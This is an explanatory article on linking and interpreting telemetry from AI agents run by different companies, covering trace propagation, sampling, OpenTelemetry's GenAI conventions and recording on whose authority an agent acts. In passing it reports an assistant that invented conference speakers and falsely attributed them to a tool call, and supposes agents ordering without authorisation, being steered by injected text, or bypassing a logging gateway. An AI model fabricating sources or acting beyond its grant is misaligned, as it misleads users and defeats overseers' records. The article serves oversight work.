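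Developers often build the agents in a system separately and add tracing to each one on its own, which produces one trace per agent with nothing to connect them. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that builds infrastructure for agents from different makers, tries to fix this with its *Observability SDK*. The SDK covers A2A, MCP and AGNTCY's own messaging system.

The kit also carries other identifiers, such as session, user and workflow IDs, from agent to agent. According to Cisco, when one agent sends a message to another over A2A, the kit opens a span for the send operation and adds the trace context and a session ID to the request's headers. It also writes a `baggage` entry that links the session ID to the current `traceparent`. Software that later reads the agents' telemetry can use these identifiers to assemble a single record of the work.

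The session ID is useful because one piece of business can involve many requests. A's agent might ask B for a quote in the morning and place the order in the afternoon. That could easily produce two traces, and a session ID would show that they belong together. However, the kit has to attach the identifiers while the agents are running. It can't rejoin traces afterwards if nobody passed the identifiers along, and C would have to read and store them for its spans to be included.

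The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) suggests giving each sub-agent its own trace and recording a link from the parent, rather than joining everything into one large tree. This keeps the main agent's trace short enough to read.

Even within a single company, linking records by trace identifier is far from universal. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents each record their model and tool calls in a separate log. Someone has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to another. The paper notes that passing trace context over A2A would make it possible to follow the request directly. IBM's team was building an observability product, so companies that specialise less in observability have probably not gone further.

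### Where the link breaks

A trace is most likely to be lost where a request passes from one company to another, because the standard allows companies to restart traces there. The W3C warns that an outsider could flood a service with requests marked for recording, which would slow it down or run up its tracing bill, or could reuse trace IDs to make the records useless. Restarting incoming traces avoids some of these problems and stops outsiders from using a trace ID to work out which requests belong together. The W3C calls this privacy risk more theoretical than practical and asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum, but says a restart may make sense for requests to and from external services. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing* likewise says that separate traces can be useful when different teams manage the client and the server.

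B could protect itself and still preserve the link by starting a new trace and storing A's trace ID in the first span. C's records would then contain B's trace ID but not A's, so only B's log would connect A's records to C's. An investigator would need B's help to match them, which could be a problem if B is the company under suspicion.

A trace can also break when a task runs for a long time or waits in a queue. B's server may accept A's task, queue it and have a different machine do the work an hour later. That machine can continue the trace only if the software saved the trace context with the task. A trace can break in a similar way in MCP. If C's tool needs more information, it can return "input required", and B's client then sends a new request, which C has to treat as independent of the earlier one. The two requests stay in the same trace only if B attaches the trace ID to both.

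According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 1 of MCP's Python package needed patches to keep the trace context while a server processed messages, but version 2 passes it on without them. The A2A Project advises developers to log the task ID alongside the trace context, which gives A and B a second way to match their records.

Some participants record nothing. If B produced no spans but forwarded A's `traceparent` unchanged, C's first span would have `a2` as its parent. The trace would be missing B's work, but A's and C's records would still be linked. If B dropped the header, that link would be lost. The developer syn-zhu reported in *fix* (2026) that this happened in kagent, software for running agents on Kubernetes, where a controller between the caller and the agent discarded the HTTP headers. C's spans can also be missing. Volkov and Eckel warn in *The State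 of MCP Observability* (2025) that MCP tools can hide the work behind an agent's calls.

Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should copy the trace values. A tutorial on DZone, a website for programmers, describes making the model pass them to the server. A model will usually copy the 55 characters correctly, but one wrong digit in the trace ID produces a valid-looking identifier that matches no existing trace.

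### When each company keeps only a sample

Busy services produce more telemetry than their owners want to pay to store, so many keep only a sample of their traces. Suppose A, B and C each keep 10 percent, chosen independently and at random. The chance that all three keep their part of a given order's trace is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If all three follow a single sampling decision, the chance is 10 percent.

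| Companies that keep their part of an order | Independent choices | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |

Out of 10,000 orders, the companies would have complete records of about 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, although each company stores the same amount either way. When they choose independently, almost all the records they store belong to orders with other parts missing. Longer chains make this worse, because *n* companies that each independently keep a share *p* of the orders will have complete records of only *pⁿ* of them.

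A can use the flag at the end of `traceparent` to share its decision about whether to record the order, so that B and C do the same. But the W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, partly because B might be much busier than A and partly because a careless or hostile caller could mark every request for recording.

OpenTelemetry has designed a method that lets B and C decide which traces to keep without following A's decision. Every company reads the last 14 digits of the trace ID as a number and keeps the trace if that number is at or above a threshold. To keep 10 percent of traces, a company sets the threshold 90 percent of the way up the range. Companies with the same threshold make the same decision because they all read the same digits. The trace ID of the glove order ends in `ce929d0e0e4736`, which is about 81 percent of the way up the range, so all three companies would discard the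 trace at a 10 percent rate.

The companies can also choose different rates. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a website that keeps all traces from its front end, one in 10 from its storage service and one in 1,000 from its cache. The front end and storage service keep every trace that the cache keeps, so one in 1,000 traces is complete. If each service selected traces independently, one in 10,000 would be complete.

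This works only if the last digits are random. Level 2 of Trace Context, which was still a draft when OpenTelemetry described the method, adds a flag to indicate this. The company that starts the trace also chooses the digits, which is a problem when the companies don't know each other. If A wanted B and C to discard their records, it could pick a trace ID that ends in zeros.

Sampling of any kind suits engineers who want to know how a service usually behaves, but it works poorly for disputes, which concern one particular order. Even if all three companies followed the same sampling decision, nine out of 10 disputed orders would leave no spans at any of them. Some services wait until a request has finished and keep the slow or failed ones. But every system involved in the glove order reported success, so a rule that kept only failures would have discarded its trace. Companies that want to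 investigate individual purchases need to keep the trace of every purchase, even if they sample their other traffic.

### Matching spans in separate stores

In AG2's example, the client and the server send their spans to the same storage system, and an engineer sees the whole trace on one screen. If the two use different systems, according to AG2, the trace ID is still the same on both sides, but someone has to search for it in each system separately.

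A, B and C would be in that position, and each search would also require a login at a different company. A's staff can send the trace ID to C and ask what happened. C's staff can find the spans in seconds if they still have them, but Trace Context, A2A and MCP do not require C to look or to show A what it finds.

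## How a shared vocabulary gives those records the same meaning

A trace ID lets investigators collect the seven spans of the glove order, but they still have to work out what each span means. B might label its call to C's ordering tool `tool_run` while C labels the same call `rpc.handle`, and neither label means much to an outsider. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, points out that two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a call to a language model is. OTLP, OpenTelemetry's transport format, carries both versions equally well.

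OpenTelemetry defines a shared vocabulary in its semantic conventions for generative AI, usually called the GenAI conventions. Before them, each framework for building agents handled telemetry differently. According to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, some had telemetry built in, and others relied on integrations with particular monitoring tools.

### Operations and fields

Most field names in the conventions start with `gen_ai.`, and the field `gen_ai.operation.name` gives the kind of step a span records. An agent's loop mostly uses three values: `invoke_agent` for a task given to an agent, `chat` for a call to a language model, and `execute_tool` for running a tool. Other values cover operations such as creating an agent and retrieving documents. Developers must use a listed value if one fits, and may define their own otherwise.

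OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the fields into four levels. The examples in the table come from the `invoke_agent` span as it stood in April 2026.

| Level | When the field appears | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | The operation; the provider of the AI model |
| Conditionally required | When a stated condition holds | The agent's name, ID and version, if available; the type of error, if the operation failed |
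| Recommended | By default, unless there is a reason to omit it | The model that answered; the number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote |
| Opt-in | Only if the user switches it on | The messages to and from the model; its standing instructions |

A span for a model call has one field for the model that the program requested, such as `gpt-4`, and another for the model that answered, such as `gpt-4-0613`. An investigator may need the second field to explain why an agent's behaviour changed from one day to the next.

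The conventions also separate the caller's view of an agent from the agent's own. OpenTelemetry recommends the span kind `CLIENT` when the agent usually runs in a different process from its caller, or when the call travels over a protocol such as HTTP. Developers may use `INTERNAL` for an agent in the same process as its caller. When one company's agent calls another's, both kinds of span should exist. The caller's span includes the request's time on the network and exists even if the request never arrived, while the other company's span covers only the work its agent did.

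### The glove order in OpenTelemetry's terms

If all three companies followed the conventions, their spans might look like this.

| Span | What happened | Span name | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | A's agent works on the purchase | `invoke_agent purchasing-agent` | `INTERNAL` |
| `a2` | A's agent sends the task to B | `invoke_agent sourcing-agent` | `CLIENT` |
| `b1` | B's agent carries out the task | `invoke_agent sourcing-agent` | `INTERNAL` |
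| `b2` | B's agent has its model compare sellers | `chat`, then the model's name | `CLIENT` |
| `b3` | B's agent calls C's ordering tool | `execute_tool place_order` | `INTERNAL` |
| `c1` | C's MCP server handles the call | `tools/call place_order` | `SERVER` |
| `c2` | C's system creates the order | `create_order` | `INTERNAL` |

The name of `c1` comes from a companion set of conventions for MCP. `c2` involves no AI, so C can choose any name for it.

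An investigator from A can now tell that `b2` is a model call and `b3` is a tool call without asking anyone at B. OpenSearch's *Instrument Agent with OpenTelemetry* describes monitoring software that does this automatically, using the operation field to sort spans into agent steps, model calls and tool calls, regardless of who wrote the agent.

In the table, `a2` and `b1` have the same name because they record the same task from two sides. Someone who counts every `invoke_agent sourcing-agent` span in the joined records will conclude that B's agent did the job twice. Counting spans of only one kind avoids this error.

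`a2` is also a problem for A's software, because the AI model's provider is a required field and A doesn't know whose model B uses, which A2A is designed to hide. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, developers fill in the field to the best of their knowledge, even though it may be wrong. That is reasonable for a program that calls a model directly, but for a call to another company's agent, the required field may contain a guess.

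The quantity is missing too. The conventions have a field for a tool's arguments, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, but it is opt-in, and many companies will leave it off to protect confidential data. If B had switched it on, the field would contain whatever arguments C's tool expects, perhaps including one called `quantity`. OpenTelemetry doesn't define what those arguments mean, so the shared vocabulary can't show whether C counts in packs or boxes.

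### One tool call in two vocabularies

OpenTelemetry's names have a rival in OpenInference, a vocabulary from the observability company Arize AI. Here is B's call to C's tool in both.

| Fact | OpenInference | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| The step ran a tool | `openinference.span.kind` = `TOOL` | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `execute_tool` |
| Which tool | `tool.name` = `place_order` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `place_order` |
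| What B's agent sent | `input.value` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| What C's tool returned | `output.value` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

If B used OpenInference and A's investigator searched the joined records for `execute_tool`, the investigator would find no tool calls and might conclude that B's agent never contacted C.

A converter can fix this by substituting row by row, with one extra rule. OpenInference uses `input.value` for the input of every kind of step, so the converter has to read the span's kind before writing that value to the tool's arguments for a tool call or to the model's messages for a model call. With that rule, the converter can also run backwards and reproduce the original span exactly.

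Reversibility is a good test of whether translating names loses information. Cloudflare, which runs software for other companies on its network, converts names from a popular toolkit for AI applications. According to Cloudflare's *Tracing*, `functionId` becomes `gen_ai.agent.name`, `agentId` becomes `gen_ai.agent.id` and `conversationId` becomes `gen_ai.conversation.id`. Other values the developer chooses to include stay under Cloudflare's own prefix. Each old name has exactly one new name, so no information is lost. The result can still mislead if a developer puts something other than an agent's name in `functionId`, and Cloudflare warns against deriving the agent's name from a user or a conversation.

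Translation loses information when one vocabulary has a concept that the other lacks. OpenInference has a span kind called `GUARDRAIL` for a step that checks an agent's input or output against safety rules. OpenTelemetry's list of operations had no counterpart in April 2026. The conventions allow a converter to invent a value, but OpenSearch's software files every operation it doesn't recognise under `FRAMEWORK`, together with routine internal steps. Guardrail checks filed there can't be picked out by category, so an investigator who wants to know whether B's agent checked its order before sending it would have lost the most useful label in the trace.

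The safest approach is to keep the original next to the translation. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an OpenInference option that does this by recording each fact under both its original and translated names. This makes spans larger, but the original data is still there if the translation is poor.

### When the names match and the meanings do not

When names differ, the mismatch a converter must resolve is at least visible. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns of a harder case, in which two systems report token counts under the same name but with different definitions.

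Providers count input tokens differently because of caching. A provider can store text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as an agent's instructions, and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic's API leaves these cached tokens out of its main input count and reports them separately, while OpenAI's includes them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the field `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include all input tokens, cached or not, and that the software writing the span should add up the provider's figures if necessary.

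Suppose an agent sends a model 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of which come from the cache. The field should contain 10,000, but an integration that just copies the main figure from Anthropic's interface would write 1,000. A cost dashboard that follows the convention would then subtract the cached tokens to get the number billed at full price, and arrive at 1,000 − 9,000 = −8,000. A negative count is visibly wrong, but a dashboard that only compares totals would show a plausible figure that is a tenth of the agent's real usage.

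Someone can correct the record if it also contains the number of cached tokens and identifies the software that wrote it. Without the cached count, a count of 1,000 tokens could mean a short request or a long one whose tokens came mostly from the cache.

The same could happen to fields that matter more in a dispute. If A and B both record a task as "completed", but A means the goods are on their way and B means its agent has stopped working, the shared field name makes the disagreement harder to spot. Companies need to share the definition as well as the name, and their engineers have to follow it.

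### Version drift

Different versions of the same vocabulary can also use different names for the same information. In version 1.37, OpenTelemetry replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes to the GenAI conventions in that release and the next four.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New name for the provider field; new layout for chat history |
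| 1.38 | An event for the results of evaluations; details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | A span for retrieving documents; fields for cached tokens; guidance on counting Anthropic's input tokens |
| 1.41 | The tool's name becomes a required part of a tool span's name; `invoke_agent` splits into separate client and internal spans |

Most of these changes are improvements. For example, the older chat layout stored each message as a separate event, and Greptime explains that long conversations produced so many events that engineers found them painful to search. But any change can break what people built on the previous version.

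Company B might have four services that each make 1,000 calls a day to Anthropic's models. Its dashboard counts the spans in which `gen_ai.system` is `anthropic`, and it shows 4,000. If engineers upgrade two of the services, and those two start to write `gen_ai.provider.name` instead, the count drops to 2,000. The dashboard shows no error, because a search that matches fewer spans is still valid. Someone may well conclude that the company has halved its AI costs, and a spending alarm set at 5,000 calls would not go off until the real figure reached 10,000.

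Engineers who know about the change can search for both names, or convert old names to new ones as data arrives. This is a nuisance within one company but harder between companies, because B can't tell when C will upgrade, and an investigator who opens a two-year-old trace has to work out which version each company used at the time.

OpenTelemetry tried to ease the change with an opt-in setting. Software that already wrote the names of version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so until its user sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`, after which it writes only the new names. This default prevents an ordinary upgrade from breaking a dashboard, but two copies of the same program can write different names depending on a setting that an outsider can't see. Two companies that both opt in may still be on different versions, because "latest" means the latest version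 that each piece of software supports.

A version label in the data would help more. OpenTelemetry lets software attach a schema URL that identifies which version of the conventions the data follows. The matching schema file can list the names that changed between versions, so a receiving program can apply the renames automatically. In June 2026, the schema URL entry in OpenTelemetry's new repository for the GenAI conventions still read "TODO".

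Some receivers infer a span's vocabulary from the name of the library that produced it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Evaluate any agent framework with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* describes an Amazon service that does this. The service uses OpenInference's vocabulary if the name begins with `openinference.instrumentation`, and OpenTelemetry's if it begins with `opentelemetry.instrumentation`. The name distinguishes the two vocabularies well enough, but it doesn't alone show which version of the vocabulary the library used.

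### Checking telemetry with Weaver

OpenTelemetry's tool for managing conventions, Weaver, works from a registry, which is a machine-readable list of field names and definitions. OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design* describes a command that compares two versions of a registry and highlights breaking changes. This command would have flagged the new provider field before any dashboard went blank. Another command, `live-check`, compares a running program's telemetry with the registry. Companies can also build their own registry on top of OpenTelemetry's, so A, B and C could define a field for order quantities and test each other's software against it.

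Arize AI uses `live-check` to test how well OpenInference's converted spans conform. Its test kit runs the software against simulated model providers, passes the resulting traces to Weaver, and prints which registry fields appeared and which were missing. The simulated providers always give the same answers, so a difference between two runs points to a change in the software.

OpenTelemetry advises developers to treat telemetry like a public programming interface and not to break it between releases. Its own GenAI conventions do not yet meet that standard, because they changed in every release from 1.37 to 1.41.

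Weaver can check the form of a field but not whether its value is correct, because it has no access to the underlying facts. A token count of 1,000 would pass even if the correct count were 10,000, because it is still a whole number under the right name.

This limit matters for an experiment described in OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026). The experiment tests whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work of adding telemetry to a framework. This work takes an engineer a long time because it involves finding suitable places in the code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and keeping it working as the framework changes. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and use Weaver to check the resulting telemetry. Engineers review the plan and the finished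 code.

Agents are well suited to the part that Weaver can verify, since they can keep correcting their code until the check passes. Matching operations to conventions is riskier. If an agent maps a guardrail check to `execute_tool`, the span is valid but has the wrong meaning, and only the engineers' review can catch the mistake. If the approach works at scale, it will remove one of companies' best reasons for not adopting the conventions, which is the cost of writing and maintaining the code.

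### Where the conventions stood in late 2026

OpenTelemetry labels the GenAI conventions "Development", which means their names and definitions can still change. In the April 2026 documents, a single span contained both stable general fields, such as `server.address` and `error.type`, and `gen_ai` fields that were not yet stable.

The project then moved the GenAI conventions to their own repository. Version 1.42.0 of the main conventions dropped the GenAI definitions, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers of the old page to the new repository. The old definitions are marked as deprecated only because they have moved. The new repository dates from 5 May, and later that month it had 123 open issues and no tagged versions, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

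Reports conflict on whether they are stable. Business Tech Navigator reported in June 2026 that the group in charge had released a stable specification. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found the repository still marked "Development" on 21 August, with no official release. Wang is almost certainly right. The repository had no tagged version in May and no schema URL in June, and a project is unlikely to publish a stable standard and still have no release two months later. The June report may have mistaken the move for a release.

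The separate repository lets the group change the GenAI conventions without waiting for the rest of OpenTelemetry, which will probably speed up both progress and drift. Companies that rely on the conventions in a contract should name a version. Until there is an official release, they would have to choose an older numbered version or an exact state of the repository's files.

### Adoption

Companies have begun to adopt the conventions before a stable version is released. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta that exports traces from its developer platform in OpenTelemetry's format. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) states that the traces follow the GenAI conventions and cover every agent turn, model call and tool use, with timings, token counts and IDs. Customers can send them to 12 named products, including Datadog, Grafana Cloud and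 Splunk, or to any other tool that accepts OTLP. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reports that MLflow had joined the list by 4 November. On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta of a version of its agent service that customers run themselves. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports that this version exports a log of each tool call and its result.

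Anthropic, the model's provider, now writes the spans itself, so customers no longer depend on a third party's guess about what its figures mean. The announcement doesn't say which version of the conventions the traces follow.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses only part of the shared vocabulary. According to Anthropic's documentation, it exports telemetry under its own names, such as `claude_code.user_prompt`. Honeycomb, an observability vendor, lists the model, conversation ID and tool name among the standard fields Claude Code does use, but finds no agent names, standard span names or token usage, and gives its customers instructions for filling these in. Anthropic's customers can therefore receive telemetry in two different vocabularies, depending on which product they use.

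A converter cannot always fill in missing data. Fiddler, another monitoring vendor, converts Claude Code's traces to its own format and warns that the spans contain neither the model's responses nor the inputs and outputs of tools. No mapping can recover this content from the spans. Claude Code also records an event that has no equivalent among OpenTelemetry's operations. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* lists this event as `tool_decision`, which shows whether a person approved a tool call or the software approved it automatically. It may be the most valuable entry in the log for accountability, but a converter that kept only standard operations would discard it.

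Other adopters also follow the conventions unevenly. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes agent software that writes both GenAI and MCP spans and passes along the W3C trace context. Microsoft refers users of its agent framework to the GenAI conventions for the meaning of its fields. Honeycomb built support specifically for version 1.40.0, according to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*. Sentry's *AI agent observability* recommends the conventions as an open standard but labels a model call `gen_ai.request`, while OpenTelemetry names the operation `chat`. A program that looks for `chat` would miss any span that used only Sentry's label.

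A product that "supports the GenAI conventions" may follow them fully or only in part. The claim is a good sign, but a buyer who depends on it should ask for a sample trace and run it through Weaver.

### What the fields leave out

Critics argue that the conventions describe an agent's steps and costs but not whether its information was current, where its conclusions came from or whether it was right. For example, Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026) describes an assistant that a developer at the company built for visitors to an AI conference. When the developer asked it to name some famous speakers, it replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and added a "founder of Stability AI" who doesn't exist.

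The assistant had called one tool, `getTracks`, which returns the conference's themes but no speakers. When the developer asked where Altman's name came from, the assistant said it had taken it from the official data through `getTracks`. The trace did list that call. In OpenTelemetry, the trace would contain an `execute_tool getTracks` span with no error, surrounded by ordinary `chat` spans, and every field would be accurate. A trace like this makes an invented answer look well supported because it shows that the agent consulted a source first.

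The developer found the problem by opening the tool call and reading its output. The trace therefore contained the evidence, but in output that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. The critics are right about traces that contain only the standard fields.

Adding a field in which the model states its source would not help much, since this model made one up when asked. Ordinary software would have to compare the answer with the data. Sentry's developer suggests checking that every person named in an answer appears in the tool's output or in the database of speakers, and notes that this doesn't need a second language model as a judge. However, developers tend to write such a check only after they have seen the failure.

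In April 2026, the standard fields for agent and model calls also included none for the age of the information an agent acts on, such as a note in its memory. Suppose C used to count gloves in boxes, ten to a pack, and switched to packs in June. B's agent still has a note from March about the boxes, so it multiplies A's 20 packs by ten and orders 200. The span for its tool call would be complete and correct, but the time on it would show only when the agent placed the order. With the model's full input, an investigator might find the note, though perhaps not its date.

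The conventions let developers record more than the critics suggest. An `invoke_agent` span can identify a data source that the agent used, retrieval has its own span, and version 1.38 added a standard event for evaluation results. But the data source's ID doesn't show which entry the agent relied on or how old that entry was, and an evaluation event exists only if someone ran an evaluation.

One can also argue for leaving the conventions as they are. Nobody expects the record of a web request to show whether the page's content was true, and a list of steps under agreed names gives investigators a good place to start, even if it isn't enough to reach a conclusion.

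The usefulness of a correctness field would also depend on who fills it in. If B's software gave its own agent a score of 0.98 for the glove order, A would be reading B's assessment of its own work. A would learn more by running its own check, but it would need the arguments that B sent to C's tool and the tool's reply.

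## Why a linked trace does not show on whose authority an agent acted

With shared identifiers and a shared vocabulary, an investigator could follow the glove order from A's request to C's dispatch and know what kind of step each span records. The investigator still wouldn't know whether anyone at A had authorised B's agent to buy from C, or how much it was allowed to spend.

A trace shows which call triggered which, but not which grant permitted each call, and the same calls can happen under different grants. A may have told B's agent to buy the gloves from any seller. Or A may have asked only for quotes, and B's agent placed an order anyway. Both cases could produce the same seven spans with the same names and parents. In the first case, the companies can dispute only the quantity, while in the second, B's agent had no right to order anything.

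### Two graphs of the same work

The fullest treatment of this difference is *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), by Mishra and Sharad, two engineers at Splunk and its parent company, Cisco. The paper defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. It describes an agent's work with two graphs (sets of points joined by arrows).

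Traces supply the execution graph, which links each event, such as a tool call, to the events it triggered. The authority graph links each delegation to any narrower delegation that an agent creates from it, for example when the agent gives part of a job to another agent. Connecting the two graphs also requires a list of which events ran under which delegation. Ordinary telemetry contains neither the authority graph nor this list.

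The two graphs can divide the same work differently. A quote and a later order, for example, can produce two traces under one delegation. A single trace can also contain two delegations if A's agent acts on a manager's grant and B's agent acts on a smaller grant that A's agent passed on.

Such mismatches are more likely with agents than with conventional programs. Agents retry failed steps, run several searches at once and hand work to other agents, so one job can span many traces. Jobs for different people may also use the same tools at the same time.

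### Why nobody can work out the grant afterwards

Mishra and Sharad prove that telemetry of the usual kind cannot reveal which events belong to which delegation. Their proof treats telemetry as a function, *F*, that takes all the facts and returns the part that the logs keep:

*F*(events, causal links, event details, delegations, assignment) = (events, causal links, event details)

The event details include the actor, tool, time and outcome, but we assume they do not include the delegation. The assignment is the list of which delegation each event ran under.

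Two or more events can be divided between two delegations in more than one way, even if each delegation must have at least one event. *F* discards the assignment of events to delegations, so it returns exactly the same telemetry for every such assignment. Nobody who has only the telemetry can tell which assignment is true.

The paper illustrates this with six actions by one agent, recorded in two traces.

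| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | First |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | Second |
| 3 | Read a file in Drive | First |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | Second |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | Second |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | First |

Mishra and Sharad compare two ways of choosing the first delegation's events, one by trace and one by tool. Their example doesn't work as printed, because choosing by the first trace and choosing by the Drive tool both give events 1, 3 and 6. It is easily repaired by assigning events 1 to 3 to one delegation and events 4 to 6 to the other, which leaves the table unchanged. Six events can be assigned to two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation has at least one event, and the telemetry is consistent with all of them.

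In another example in the paper, the answers do conflict. An agent takes five actions in a document store and in Slack within a short period, and each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time suggests one job, grouping them by tool suggests two, and grouping them by trace suggests five.

The proof is close to a truism, since it assumes that the telemetry omits the delegation and concludes that nobody can read the delegation from the telemetry. It doesn't show that guesses about the delegation are usually wrong. For instance, if a company always used exactly one trace per delegation, the trace ID would be a reliable guide to the delegation.

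To settle a dispute over who authorised the order, A, B and C have to record the delegation itself, at the moment the agent uses it. The result shows that recording more spans with more precise times would add detail to the execution graph but would not settle the dispute.

### Four requirements

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if someone can find every event under a given delegation, and under any delegation created from it, without guessing from timestamps. They derive four requirements.

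| Requirement | What the telemetry must do |
|---|---|
| Persistent delegation context | Attach a lasting delegation ID to every event |
| Separation of authority and causality | Let delegations and traces divide the events differently |
| Delegation closure | Record which delegation each new one came from, so that a search can include its descendants |
| Common names across tools | Describe actions and resources in the same way, whichever tool the agent used |

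A session ID doesn't show which grant an agent acted under. Organisation B's agent may open its own session when organisation A's request arrives, and another if the first attempt fails, so the work under one grant could have several session IDs. A session ID also has no parent, so someone who found B's session would see no link from it to the grant that A's manager made.

A delegation ID that each agent writes into a header is better but still not enough. It can travel from company to company, but nothing establishes who may create one or whom it belongs to. B's agent could copy the ID of a grant with broader permissions into its request, by mistake or deliberately. If the ID is missing, C can't tell whether there was no delegation or some software on the way dropped the header.

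The user and agent IDs in Kube Agentic Networking's proposal identify the two parties but not the grant under which the agent is acting. If A's manager gives the same agent €100 for gloves and €5,000 for furniture, requests under both grants contain the same pair of IDs. The proposal also adds a span for each access rule that a gateway checks. In its example, a gateway refuses an agent's request to delete a customer's data, and the spans show that no rule permitted it. An investigator could learn from these spans why the gateway blocked or allowed a call, but not which grant the agent was using.

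### A common event format and a gateway

Mishra and Sharad propose an event format, the Common Information Model, that meets all four requirements. Every event has seven required fields. For B's call to C's ordering tool, they might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `time` | When B's gateway saw the call |
| `event_id` | `e7` |
| `delegation_id` | `d2` |
| `principal.user_id` | A's purchasing manager |
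| `agent.agent_id` | `sourcing-agent` |
| `tool.name` | C's ordering service |
| `action.semantic` | `invoke` |

The last field holds a verb from a short common list, whose core verbs are `read`, `write`, `share` and `invoke`. Optional fields cover the parent delegation, the trace and span IDs, the resource and its sensitivity, and whether the action went outside the organisation. The format leaves out prompts and file contents.

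A search for `d2` would find this event even if B's work were spread over ten traces. If the parent field links `d2` to `d1`, the manager's original grant to A's agent, a search for `d1` and its descendants would also find the event. That shows whose authority the agent used. But the format has no field for the terms of the grant, so an investigator has to look up `d2` elsewhere to find the spending limit.

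The format also can record only one delegation per event. Suppose B had another customer who wanted 180 packs, and B's agent merged the two orders into one call for 200, all of which C then sent to A. That call used two grants, but the event could record only one, so a single customer would appear to have authorised the whole order.

A gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, writes these events. It confirms who is making the grant, then issues a delegation ID tied to that person or service. It attaches the ID to each tool call, translates the tool's name for the operation into one of the common verbs, and saves the event. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound. It treats anything the agent reports about itself as a hint, and relies on its own observations if the two conflict.

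The gateway observes actions but doesn't block them. It records the authority an agent used but not the intent behind the action. If an attacker's hidden text led B's agent to order 200 packs, the order would still appear under A's grant, because the agent used that grant.

An agent can bypass a gateway by calling a tool the gateway doesn't cover, and the gateway will have no record of the call. Mishra and Sharad argue that the missing records may be a clue, if a tool on the company's list has no events when there should be some. They also consider an employee who splits a suspicious job across many small grants. Each grant would look harmless, but all of them would name the same person, so an investigator could search by person.

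### How well guesses did in a simulation

Mishra and Sharad simulated a company with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files to measure how badly ordinary methods reconstruct delegations. Between 10 and 40 percent of users had more than one delegation active at once, and 60 to 80 percent of events had trace IDs. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel and then combined the results. In the second, agents handed work to other agents. In the third, an agent kept retrying and changing course.

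The comparison covered three ways of guessing which events belong together. Trace-only grouping uses the trace ID, or a session ID if there is no trace. The time-window method groups events that happen within a few seconds or minutes of each other. The hybrid method combines traces, sessions and time windows with the user, agent and tool, which is roughly what corporate security teams do now.

The table gives medians. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the evidence, so 1 is best. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method put in the right group. The figure in brackets is the 5th percentile, which about 95 percent of delegations reached or exceeded.

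| Measure | Parallel reads | Several agents | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: trace only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguity: time window | 169 | 10,856 | 130 |
| Ambiguity: hybrid | 1,543 | 107,718 | 1,107 |
| Recall: trace only | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Recall: time window | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) | 1 (0.68) |
| Recall: hybrid | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Disconnected pieces per delegation | 35 | 1 | 55 |

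The paper's text differs from its results table in two places. In the text, the ambiguity of 10,856 is given for trace-only grouping and the recall of 0.79 for the hybrid, but the table lists both under the time window. The table is more plausible because each delegation in the workflow with several agents formed a single connected trace, so grouping by trace should have worked well there.

The last row shows that in two of the three workflows, the typical delegation was split into dozens of pieces with no causal link between them. As a result, trace-only grouping found only 4 to 6 percent of a typical delegation's events. Trace-only grouping also had an ambiguity of 1, so a method can produce a single answer that is badly wrong.

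The high recall scores are less impressive than they look, because recall doesn't penalise a method for including unrelated events in a group. If a delegation covers 10 events and a method groups them with 990 events from other delegations, its recall is perfect, although only 1 percent of the group belongs there. Putting every event in the company into one group would also give perfect recall. Mishra and Sharad report no measure of this error, so the hybrid's perfect recall may only mean that its groups were too large.

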